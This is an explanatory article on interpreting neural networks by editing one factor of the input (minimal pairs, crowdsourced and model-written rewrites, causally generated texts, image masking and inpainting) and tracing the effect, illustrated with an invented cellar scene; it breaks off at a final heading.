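# Interpreting neural networks by changing one factor of the input and tracing the effect

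## The idea of starting from the input

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines these steps by adjusting the network's weights, which number in the billions in large models, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody knows in much detail how the finished network works. One way interpretability researchers try to find out is to change a single known factor of the input, such as an object in a scene or a name in a prompt, and follow the change through the network to its output.

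### Layers, tokens and activations

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes the list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. If x is the input, the first layer computes a₁ = f₁(x), the second computes a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on up to the last layer, which computes the output y. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. After training, the weights are fixed but the activations still change with the input, so activations are the natural place to look for what a network does with a particular input.

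A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Every layer computes a separate list of activations for each token, and components called attention heads move information between tokens, so the activations at the word "table" can depend on a much earlier word. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. Beckers (2025) describes in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* how the software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model behaves, at least approximately, as an ordinary function y = f(x) from a prompt to an output.

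Whoever runs the network can see every neuron and how active it is, as Astral Codex Ten points out in *The Story So Far*. Seeing the activity isn't enough to know what it means.

### Two places to begin

Much recent work begins with the activations. Studying neurons one by one is mostly disappointing, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A favoured explanation is that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept would then correspond to a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons), and only a few concepts would be active on any one input.

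A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find such directions. A researcher runs the language model on a large body of text and collects its activations a at one layer. The SAE converts each a into a much longer list of scores s₁, s₂, s₃, …, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. It then approximates a as the sum s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …, where the d's are directions from a dictionary that the SAE learns during training. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus, in a common version, a penalty on the total size of the scores, which keeps most of them at zero. The procedure uses no labels for concepts such as lamps or dogs, so a person or another language model labels each latent afterwards by reading the passages on which it is active and writing down what they seem to share.

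Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as a correlational method. The rebuilt activations never match the originals perfectly, and nobody has a list of the true features to check the dictionary against. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that more than one dictionary may rebuild the activations well, and that automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure. Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving SAEs lower priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

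Interpretation can also start outside the network, with something the experimenter already knows about the input. For example, the experimenter can take a description that mentions a lamp, remove the lamp, run the network on both versions, and compare the outputs and the activations at each layer. Because the experimenter made the change, they know what caused any difference in the activations before they measure it.

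Mueller and colleagues write that much early interpretability work altered inputs to see where a model's decisions changed, whereas researchers now mostly try to identify the internal components responsible for a behaviour. They trace the first hints of this shift to 2017 and 2018. Altering the input alone reveals only a total effect, which is the difference in a chosen output measure between the original and edited inputs. Even a large total effect does not show which components are involved, so researchers also need to compare activations to identify them.

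### A proposal on LessWrong

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a spelling task to examine SAEs. On 25 September 2024, in a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers present their results, the user tailcalled proposed starting instead from variation in exogenous factors, meaning things that come from outside the network. One could take a text that describes a scene, delete the sentences about individual objects, and map how those changes flow through the network. But tailcalled thought this probably suited vision models better, because nobody has a good idea of what people will end up using a language model for, which makes it hard to choose a representative task for interpreting one.

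Joseph Bloom, one of the paper's authors, replied that the team had done this. They had tested whether Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, could identify the first letter of a word, and had then looked for the latents that carried the letter to the answer, using simple classifiers (probes) for comparison. No set of 26 latents carried this information to the answer.

Bloom had a point, because the team compared the latents with the first letter of a word, a fact about the input that can be known without looking inside the model. But Bloom also said the study aimed to measure error in the SAE method, whereas tailcalled wanted a way to explain models. Spelling seemed to tailcalled too simple a task to be much of a guide, because a letter belongs to one token, while an object in a realistic task spans many tokens and appears in many forms. Since an SAE latent reads the activations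 at a single token, tailcalled expected latents to be useless for such objects.

That last step is too quick, since attention lets the activations at one token gather information from earlier ones. Experiments would have to show how much they gather. tailcalled ultimately hoped for a taxonomy of root causes and tools to identify them. One admittedly half-baked example was software that reads the logs of a chatbot that has done something weird and extracts the kind of user the model had inferred.

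The proposal reflects a broader doubt. In *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, tailcalled argues that things in the world leave traces all over a network during training, and that there is no reason for those traces to be concentrated in one place. One commenter replied that later computations would work better with a single shared representation of, say, a king than with many incomplete copies. Another thought the right description of the weights might exist without matching any neuron or layer. tailcalled agreed that a language model will represent the word "king", but denied that this amounts to representing kings or the conflicts between farmers and bandits that, in tailcalled's account, gave rise to them. The distinction between a sentence and the situation it describes doesn't depend on that history of kings.

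### A lamp, a dog and a box

Suppose a model reads this scene: "The cellar has no windows. A lit lamp stands on the table. A dog sleeps by the door. A cardboard box lies under the stairs." It is then asked, "Could someone read a newspaper here?" The output measure is the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the next token. A sensible reader would answer yes because of the lamp, so deleting the lamp sentence should lower the probability, while deleting the dog sentence should barely change it. If deleting the lamp sentence lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.2 (invented figures), the total effect would be −0.7.

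Deleting the sentence is slightly different from removing the lamp, though, because a description that never mentions a lamp leaves open whether there is one. A photograph of the cellar without the lamp would be dark. Distinguishing the sentence from the lamp requires some terms from the theory of causation.

### Causal models and two meanings of "exogenous"

The standard tool is the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. The model also has a function that computes each endogenous variable from other variables, and a probability distribution over the exogenous ones. The paper's smallest example is a game with two dice. The rolls U₁ and U₂ are exogenous, and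 their sum X = U₁ + U₂ and difference Y = U₁ − U₂ are endogenous.

An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. In the dice game, do(X = 2) amounts to someone misreporting the sum as 2. If a player actually sees a sum of 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference must be zero. The false report doesn't change the dice, so the chance of a zero difference stays at one in six. A counterfactual is the outcome that an intervention would have produced in one particular case, given the exogenous values that case actually had. An example is the difference this same roll would have given if someone had reported a sum of 2.

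In the cellar example, let z list the facts behind the text: whether there is a lamp, a dog, a box. Some writing process g turns these facts into the text, x = g(z), and the network turns the text into its answer, y = f(x). The goal of a counterfactual edit is to produce the text that g would have produced if one entry of z had been different.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, use the same chain to explain image classifiers, with an extra variable for everything else that shapes the input, which for a text would include the choice of words. They separate a network's prediction from the thing it predicts. The text causes the model to answer "yes", but it has no effect on whether the cellar is lit. *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) treats a clinical note as the product of concepts, here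 a patient's symptoms, combined through g. It distinguishes rewriting the note without a symptom from leaving the note unchanged and removing the symptom from the model's representation of it. The second requires a way to find the symptom inside the model.

Which variable is exogenous in x = g(z), y = f(x) depends on what the causal model includes. If the model includes only the network, the input x is exogenous. Beckers treats the prompt this way, as a root variable with no causes inside the model, and a user can set it to anything. If the model also includes the writing of the text, x is endogenous and z, the lamp and the dog, is exogenous. The proposal on LessWrong requires both meanings of "exogenous", because its author wants to edit sentences, which are part of x, to learn how the network responds to objects, which are entries of z.

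*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for the true features of an object and the inputs given to an algorithm. The two normally have the same values, but an experimenter can set the inputs to different ones. The experimenter can then study what the algorithm does with an input without knowing how the features cause one another in the world.

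They show what goes wrong otherwise with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, a relevance score that averages over the cases in the data that match the known input gives x₂ a relevance of 1/4. A score that sets one input and lets the other vary as it usually does gives x₂ zero, which is correct. The same mistake is easy to make with a model trained on many stories in which lamps and night appear together.

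Some authors draw the boundary further out. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates CVs and other texts from a causal model in which concepts such as a candidate's race and experience have causes and effects of their own. The concepts are therefore endogenous, and only random noise and background material, such as a persona for the writer, counts as exogenous. In the cellar example, the lamp would likewise be endogenous if someone had lit it because night had fallen, since turning night into day would then also put out the lamp. The LessWrong thread uses "exogenous" more loosely, and there the lamp is exogenous either way because it gets its value outside the network.

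### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The medical questions below come from Bareinboim and colleagues, and the questions about refusal, when a language model declines a request, come from Joshi and colleagues.

| Level | Medicine | Refusal | The cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | Do scenes with lamps get "yes" more often? |
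| Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Across many scenes, does removing the lamp lower the probability of "yes"? |
| Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | For this harmful prompt, which the model obeyed, what change in activations would have made it refuse? | Would the model have said "yes" to this very scene without its lamp? |

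Questions at different levels can have opposite answers. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74 per cent of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not. Yet 25 per cent would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40 per cent if no one were. The treated patients were more likely to live anyway, because doctors in the example prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop. A third-level question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it, and the answer is about 2 per cent.

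A theorem in the same work shows more generally that data from one level are almost never enough to answer a question at a higher one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised and unsupervised learning at the level of seeing, and Joshi and colleagues put the evidence from training an SAE there too. Setting a prompt is already a form of doing, which matters when choosing where to begin.

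Even the third level is partly within reach for a network, because an experimenter can run the same weights again on the edited prompt, whereas nobody can revive a dead patient and try the drug. Beckers writes that at temperature zero, everyone agrees that the new output is the counterfactual one. Opinions differ when the output is sampled at random. Chatzi and colleagues, and independently Ravfogel and colleagues, base their counterfactuals on the details of how the software samples tokens, which biases the new output towards the old one. Beckers holds that a fresh run is right in general, and that closeness to the old output is an extra requirement that is useful for some purposes but hinders explanation. The cellar question avoids this dispute because the experimenter can read the probability of "yes" before any token is sampled.

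Joshi and colleagues are more guarded, and call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They mean claims about the same prompt under a change to the activations that nobody has made, where it is also uncertain what the change means. When the prompt itself is edited, the uncertainty is about the text. Toker and colleagues separate the textual counterfactual, the text that a different z would have produced, from the prediction counterfactual, the network's output on that text. Running f again gives only the output. The text depends on g, and Toker and colleagues can compute it because they built g themselves, using a language model at temperature zero as the writer and holding all the noise constant. The cellar example has no such g. If the cellar had no lamp, the writer might have left the sentence out, or might have written that it was too dark to see the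 dog.

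## How to make inputs that differ in one factor

Deleting the lamp sentence from the cellar scene changes more than the lamp. The text loses seven of its 25 words. If each word and full stop counts as one token, the word "dog" moves from position 16 to position 8, so an experimenter who compares the activations at position 8 would be comparing "lit" with "dog". The deletion also removes the table, which no other sentence mentions. These are all off-target changes, meaning changes to anything other than the factor the experimenter meant to alter, and any of them might affect the output.

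Swapping words avoids the shift in position but creates other problems. "A broken lamp stands on the table" has the same number of words as the original, but it states that the lamp gives no light, which the deletion doesn't. "A clay jug stands on the table" removes the lamp and adds a jug. Removing an object from a photograph can leave a smudge, and a long, realistic prompt may mention the same object in a dozen places.

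No edit to a text changes only one factor. The methods below hold different things fixed, and they range from automatic edits that cost a fraction of a cent per text to edits that take linguists months.

### Minimal pairs and templates

The oldest method, which comes from linguistics, is to make a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one factor and as little else as possible. Linguists have long used people's judgements of such sentences as evidence about grammar. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of minimal pairs on language models to Tal Linzen and colleagues, who in 2016 took English sentences from Wikipedia and switched the verb between singular and plural. The models of the time performed poorly when other nouns stood between the subject and its verb.

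*BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, made minimal pairs standard. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, and each set isolates one contrast. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example pair "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". A model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence.

Linguists wrote templates (sentence patterns with slots) for these pairs, and a program filled the slots from a vocabulary. Everything outside the contrast stays the same within a pair. Writing the templates takes linguists' time, but generating another thousand pairs from them takes almost no extra work. However, filling slots this way doesn't ensure that the sentences make sense. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's sentences for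 having little variety in structure and often implausible meanings. A network's response to odd sentences of under ten tokens may be a poor guide to its response to ordinary prose.

More recent benchmarks start from sentences that people wrote. Jumelet and colleagues built more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages by finding a subject and its verb in a grammatically annotated text and automatically changing the verb's form. This change may not produce an error. In Turkish, a plural subject can take either a plural or a singular verb, so both versions of "the boys walk" are correct. In the annotated Turkish texts, 84 per cent of plural subjects that came before their verb had a singular verb, compared with 1 per cent in the Dutch texts. A model that prefers the singular verb in Turkish is following normal usage, even when that verb is labelled as the error. Jumelet and colleagues used such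 counts to check whether each language had the rule that the altered sentences were meant to break.

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. It pairs "She does not drink milk anymore" with "She drinks milk anymore". Speakers of 17 languages reviewed a sample, and in 61 of 638 judgements (9.6 per cent) they flagged the pair as lacking the intended contrast. Two thirds of a typical sample consisted of pairs on which models had the strongest preferences, right or wrong, so the rate among all pairs could differ. English had the highest rate, at 30 per cent. Many English words have several meanings, and removing the negation sometimes left an acceptable sentence in which the word had a different meaning.

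Even a pair with the right contrast can mislead. Güven and colleagues also tried a 5-gram model, which uses only how often sequences of up to five words occur. It chose the correct sentence in 8,456 of the 12,866 pairs. Large multilingual models averaged 94.5 per cent on the pairs that the 5-gram model got right and 87.7 per cent on the others. So a network could prefer the correct sentence because of how it handles negation, or because some short strings of words are rarer than others.

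Length must also be controlled for when the output measure is the probability of a whole sentence, since every extra word lowers that probability. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a Romanian benchmark, corrects for this with the score (log p(s) − log u(s)) / n, where p(s) is the probability the model assigns to the sentence s, u(s) is the probability of s based only on the frequencies of its separate words, and n is its number of tokens. To make the pairs, linguists wrote about ten for each of 50 phenomena, and Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote 6,000 more from examples. Human annotators agreed on 5,942 of those.

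It is easier to follow a change through a network using two correct sentences with different right answers. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of "The manager" and "The managers", which should be followed by "is" and "are" respectively. The experimenter knows that the number of the noun has changed and how the next word should change. The two inputs also have the same number of words, so their activations can be compared position by position. Few factors are this convenient to change. For example, changing a well-lit cellar to a dark one in natural prose takes more than adding an "s".

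### Asking people to rewrite

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to make the change by hand. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote each review as the diner would have written it if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been better or worse, or if the diner hadn't mentioned that aspect. In the cellar example's terms, the workers stood in for the unknown writing process g. The collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals. At 25 cents an edit, the 12,790 new texts would have cost about $3,200, before checking.

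Each worker decides what to keep fixed when editing a text. For 99 per cent of the edits, a majority of five other workers agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. That is an excellent result, but it is little evidence that the edits left everything else unchanged. One randomly chosen pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" One worker was trying to make the ambiance bad and another was trying to hide it. The labels for the two texts differ only in ambiance, yet raters gave them one star and five stars. Another worker, asked to add noise to "this is a HOTEL restaurant", wrote "this is an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the mention of the hotel.

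The collection is useful for defining effects, because it has the outputs of both people and networks for the same edits. Let x be an original text, x′ its edited version, and m the output measure, such as the number of stars a classifier predicts. The total effect for this input is

TE(x, x′) = m(x′) − m(x).

The average total effect is the mean of these differences over all pairs with the same kind of edit. Abraham and colleagues found that changing the food from bad to good raised human raters' scores by an average of 1.84 stars, and raised the predictions of a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, by 1.90. The same change to service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42, so service affected the classifier more than it affected people.

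### Generating both texts from a causal model

When people rewrite a text to change one factor, nobody knows what the original writer would have written. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem in LIBERTy because they know the causal model behind every text. The texts are interviews with nurses, posts by patients and personal statements by job applicants.

One of the equations in the nurse model sets the department:

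department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise).

A nurse's gender counts as 1 for male and 0 for female, race is 0 for African American, and the departments include intensive care (1) and psychiatry (2). Suppose the noise for an African American man is 0.8 (an invented value). The formula gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. To make the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep the noise at 0.8, change the gender to female, and recalculate. The formula now gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, so she works in intensive care. GPT-4o then writes a new interview using the same template and background details about the nurse.

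This edit deliberately changes two facts, the gender and the department. Gender influences department in this invented world, so both should change if the question is what would follow from a different gender. The department should stay the same when testing how a network responds to the mention of gender alone. A human editor or a language model told to "change only the gender" will usually leave the department unchanged, so researchers need to define "one factor" before anyone makes the edit.

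Even when the causal model is known, the wording can vary in ways the model's equations don't require. In one example from Toker and colleagues, the man is called James, and he trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse. His female counterpart has no name and trained as a practical nurse from the start, and two of the interviewer's questions come later in her version. Toker and colleagues count these differences as part of the counterfactual because GPT-4o is part of their writing process, but for someone who wants to trace gender through a network, the differences are off-target changes.

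Preparing the inputs takes most of the work. For the patients' posts, the researchers extracted story outlines from 1,310 Reddit posts and had another model, Gemini, write 1,200 sets of personal details. The model that writes the texts also limits how realistic they are. Thirteen annotators found 94.2 per cent of the intended facts in the texts they checked, but only 84.7 per cent in the job applications, possibly because GPT-4o writes more cautiously about sensitive facts about applicants.

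### Asking a language model to rewrite

By far the cheapest way to change one factor in existing texts is to instruct a language model to rewrite them. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each for about $60. That is roughly an eighth of a cent per rewrite, or a two-hundredth of what the crowdworkers earned.

Studies disagree about whether rewrites by a language model work better than other methods. On the restaurant reviews, earlier researchers found that such rewrites predicted the effects of human edits better than any other method they tried. On their own texts, Toker and colleagues found that rewrites by Gemini did worse than looking up existing texts that were similar but had the desired value. The average distance between the estimated and true effects was 0.55 for the rewrites and 0.34 for the looked-up texts, where zero is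 a perfect score.

Toker and colleagues think rewrites did well on the restaurant reviews because people and language models both change as little as they can when they edit. In their own data, by contrast, a change has consequences that an editor who hasn't seen the equations won't know about. These unknown consequences are surely part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it, because the rewrites did worst on the patients' posts (0.67), where most symptoms influence nothing else in the causal model. Differences in wording probably contributed too, since GPT-4o wrote the reference texts afresh, while Gemini edited the originals.

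Causal instructions did not clearly help either. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job applications and chose one that told Gemini which other facts might change as a result of the edit. That prompt's average error was 0.57, slightly worse than the 0.54 for a prompt that told Gemini to keep every other fact fixed.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues assume that rewrites will have off-target changes and try to make these cancel out. They study reward models, the networks developers use to score a chatbot's replies when training it. In one experiment, the factor was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on the score. They then added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel.

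One such review, with typos in 30 per cent of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and, without being asked, corrected the spelling. The new version scored −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Reber and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. This third version also had no typos and scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

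In general, let R be the score, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of the text y that sets the factor to w, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. For a text that has the factor, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and for a text that lacks it, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

RATE averages these differences over all the texts. It compares only the two rewrites, so typos in the original don't enter the comparison, and the second rewrite can be useful without restoring the original. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and to "My ex-girlfriend" in the second. It had no reason to add "ex-", but the addition is in both rewrites, so it doesn't make them differ.

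Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two conditions. One is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the true effect of a factor is 1.5, and rewriting in either direction adds 0.4 to the score by tidying the prose. If the original has the factor, comparing it with a rewrite that removes the factor gives 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. Comparing that rewrite with a second one that restores the factor gives the correct (1.5 + 0.4) − 0.4 = 1.5. But if GPT-4o tidied only when it removed the factor, and the second rewrite undid the tidying, comparing the two rewrites would also give 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1.

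The cellar example breaks this condition. A rewriter tends to shorten the text when it removes the lamp and lengthen it when it puts the lamp back. The two rewrites therefore differ in length by about as much as the original and the first rewrite did, so RATE can't separate the effect of the lamp from that of the extra words. RATE corrects only for changes the rewriter makes every time, such as fixing typos, and not for changes that come with the factor itself.

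The other condition is that the off-target changes shift the score by the same amount whatever the factor's value. For example, a network might fail to recognise a lamp when the text calls it a "lmap". The lamp would then have no effect in the original text, but it would have one in the two rewrites, which correct the spelling. RATE would give the effect for the corrected text, which may well be more interesting but isn't the effect in the original.

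Within these limits the method did well. As Reber and colleagues increased the number of typos in the reviews that started with a vowel, the estimates from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while those from RATE stayed close to it. On real reward models, RATE gave a much smaller estimate of the preference for long answers than a plain comparison of long and short answers did, so some of the well-known "length bias" of reward models may come from the data rather than from the models. However, the errors cancel only on average, so they may not cancel in the particular pair a researcher wants to follow through a network.

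### Changing two things at once

All of these methods usually change one factor at a time, which can lead to wrong conclusions even when every edit is perfect. An example with invented figures uses four versions of the cellar scene, with and without the lamp and with and without the dog. The output measure is now the log-odds of "yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes".

| | Dog | No dog |
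|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| No lamp | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The lamp adds 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 to the log-odds when the dog is in the scene, and 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 when it isn't. The difference of 0.5 is the interaction between the two factors, and no single edit to the original can reveal it. Deleting only the lamp lowers the log-odds by 2.0, and deleting only the dog lowers them by 0.5. These effects add up to 2.5, but deleting both objects lowers the log-odds by only 2.0. Someone who deletes only the dog may conclude that the network associates dogs with reading, but in a cellar without a lamp, the dog makes no difference.

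The average effect of the lamp also depends on the scenes in the sample. The average is 1.75 if half of the scenes have a dog, and 1.95 if nine in ten do. An average is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the scenes.

Interactions also depend on the scale of measurement. If the four log-odds were 3.0, 1.0, 2.0 and 0.0, the lamp would add 2.0 with or without the dog, so there would be no interaction. In probabilities, however, the same lamp would add 22 percentage points with the dog and 38 without it. RATE's requirement that effects add up may likewise hold for log-odds and fail for probabilities.

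A more serious problem arises when either of two causes is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a lit candle stands beside the lamp, and the log-odds are 3.0 with either light or both and 1.0 in the dark. Deleting only the lamp or only the candle leaves the log-odds at 3.0, so an experimenter who tried each deletion separately would conclude that the network ignores light. Mueller argues that research on neural networks systematically misses causes of this kind because it relies on asking what would have happened if one thing had been different.

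Testing every combination solves the problem, but the number of texts doubles with each added object, from four for two objects to 1,024 for ten. A compromise is to start from the full scene and delete each object and each pair of objects in turn, which takes 56 texts for ten objects, counting the original. This would reveal the effect of the lamp and the candle, but it would miss the effect of three candles, because deleting any two leaves the third.

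### Checking an edit

People can check a pair of texts by reading both versions and judging whether the intended factor changed, whether anything else did, and whether the new text still sounds natural. The first judgment is the easiest, but the restaurant reviews show that it is little help in telling whether anything else changed. Toker and colleagues asked their annotators how plausible it was that the same person had written both texts in two parallel worlds, and the answers averaged 4.44 out of 5. Readers are good at noticing contradictions but bad at noticing that a text has become a little shorter or better punctuated, and a network may pick up either change.

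For those changes, a sham edit works better, meaning an edit that follows the same procedure but should not change the output. The sentence about the cardboard box has seven words, like the lamp sentence, and has no bearing on whether anyone can read. If deleting it lowers the log-odds by 0.1 and deleting the lamp sentence lowers them by 2.0, the change in length probably explains little of the larger drop. The match isn't perfect, because the box sentence comes after the dog, so deleting it doesn't shift the dog's position as deleting the lamp sentence does. A better sham would put the box sentence where the lamp sentence is now.

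Rewriting twice also provides a sham edit, with no further editing needed. The second rewrite is supposed to restore the factor, so the original and the final version should receive the same score. For the review with the typos, the scores were −7.6 and −5.6, which shows that the rewrites changed something else that affects the score. Reber and colleagues also compared the scores of a set of chatbot replies before and after two rewrites of their sentiment, and the distribution had clearly shifted. A sham edit that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that does, because two off-target changes can offset each other.

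Making the same change in several ways is also useful. A lit lamp on the table, a lantern burning on a shelf and a bulb that someone forgot to switch off all give enough light to read a newspaper. If only the word "lamp" changes the model's answer, the experimenter has found the effect of that word rather than the effect of light.

Abraham and colleagues collected two independent edits of the same review with the same goal in 176 cases, which shows how much the wording matters. The ratings in most pairs differed by no more than one star, and the researchers concluded that this variation had no major impact. That seems right for the average over many reviews. But changing a restaurant from noisy to quiet raised the rating by only 0.72 stars on average, so for a single review the choice of words can matter as much as the change in noise level.

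## What happens when an object is removed from an image

In a photograph of the cellar, the lamp is a patch of pixels. An experimenter can outline that patch and change it without altering or moving any other pixel, so the activations from the two versions can be compared position by position. In a text, the lamp has no such outline to follow. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar contrast between visual explanations, which often divide a picture into regions, and textual ones, which divide a category into concepts.

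An experimenter who removes a lamp from a picture of a cellar has to decide whether to remove its light too. Erasing only the lamp leaves its light on the walls, which makes the scene physically impossible but still tests how a network responds to the lamp's pixels. To test how the network would respond to a cellar with no lamp, the experimenter has to darken the walls as well.

Most of this research uses classifiers, which compute a score for each possible label and output the highest-scoring label. The output measure m is usually the score of the label that the classifier gave the original image x. If x′ is the image without the object, the score drops by m(x) − m(x′), the negative of the total effect.

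### Covering the object

The quickest way to remove an object is to paint over it in a flat colour. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) treat each pixel as either visible or masked. They search for a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to output its original label when all other pixels are masked. They also search for pixels that change the label when masked. The whole search takes about six seconds per image on ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

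Showing more of a picture can make its label wrong, even when the pixels already visible were enough for the right one. In one photograph of a ladybug, revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the label from "ladybug" to "eft", a young newt. The complete photograph gives "ladybug" again. In a photograph of a washbasin, the minimal set of pixels gave the right label with a confidence of only 0.04, a larger set gave 0.76, and the whole picture gave 0.6. The effect of covering a region evidently depends heavily on what else is visible.

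Masking part of an image hides what was there but also adds the mask, which can itself change the network's output. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and ran ResNet-50 on the result. The network gave a wrong label (crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling) whether they covered the most important regions, the least important ones or a random selection. It was responding to the mask, whose black squares resemble a crossword puzzle, so the change in its output was a poor measure of how much it had depended on the covered parts of the worm.

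Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. It shifts a classifier's outputs towards unrelated labels and interferes with its use of the parts that remain visible. They also tested LIME, a popular tool that covers many combinations of regions and uses the outputs to estimate how much each region matters. When regions were blacked out, LIME's explanations were inconsistent and no better than random ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that removing pixels at random can change a classification more than removing them in an orderly way, because the pattern of holes may add information.

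With vision transformers, experimenters can avoid much of this problem. These models cut an image into squares and treat each square as a token, much as a language model treats a word, so an experimenter can leave out the tokens for the unwanted region. When Jain and colleagues did this with the flatworm image, a small vision transformer either kept its original label or gave a reasonable one for what was left.

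### Filling the gap

Other experimenters fill the hole with whatever might have been behind the object. A generative model can do this automatically, a technique called inpainting. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty and colleagues (2018) used inpainting to measure how much vision models depend on context. For classification, they removed objects from all 80 categories in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, they removed objects from 90 categories in another collection, ADE20k, and measured the effects on all 140. The other 50 categories are "stuff" such as ground and sky, which has no clear outline to cut along.

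The design works well because the experimenters measured the labels of things they hadn't removed. If they remove a car from a street scene and leave the pavement, the pavement's pixels should keep their label. If the label changes, either the model was using the car to recognise the pavement or the inpainting itself caused the change. Shetty and colleagues found that the inpainting affected only the region around the removed object. They also trained models on edited images so that the models would depend less on context.

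Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, did the same for models that answer questions about pictures. Some of their edits should not change the answer, such as removing a dog when the question is about the colour of an umbrella. Others should change it predictably, such as removing one of three sheep when the question is how many there are. The models often failed these tests, which showed that they relied on accidental associations in their training data. Training on edited images made the answers flip much less. The models in both studies are long out of date.

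Inpainting can cause off-target changes of its own, since the generative model may leave a trace of the object or invent a new one. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, checked for both problems when they moved dogs into new surroundings. To get an empty background, they had a generative model erase the dog from a second photograph in three different ways. They then ran an object detector on each result to find leftover or invented animals, and used the cleanest result only if it passed a threshold. They also inspected 100 pairs by eye for each type of edit and revised the procedure if more than five failed.

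### Building the scene from parts

No repair is necessary if the experimenter made the image. In UrbanCars, a collection of images for testing classifiers, a program makes each image by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. To remove the second object, the program builds the image again without it, which restores the exact pixels that were behind it. As with the texts that Toker and colleagues generated, the experimenter knows g and can run it again with one fact changed.

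The builders of such a collection can also choose which cars, backgrounds and objects appear together. In the UrbanCars training images, the background matches the type of car 95 per cent of the time, and the second object independently matches it just as often. A classifier can therefore do well in training while barely using the car. In Wang and Lu's tests, an ordinary classifier averaged 95 per cent accuracy, but only 48 per cent on the worst combination of car, background and object. The images are not fully realistic, since cut-out objects cast no shadows on the street behind them, and a network might respond differently to a real street.

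### When it is too late to withdraw a cue

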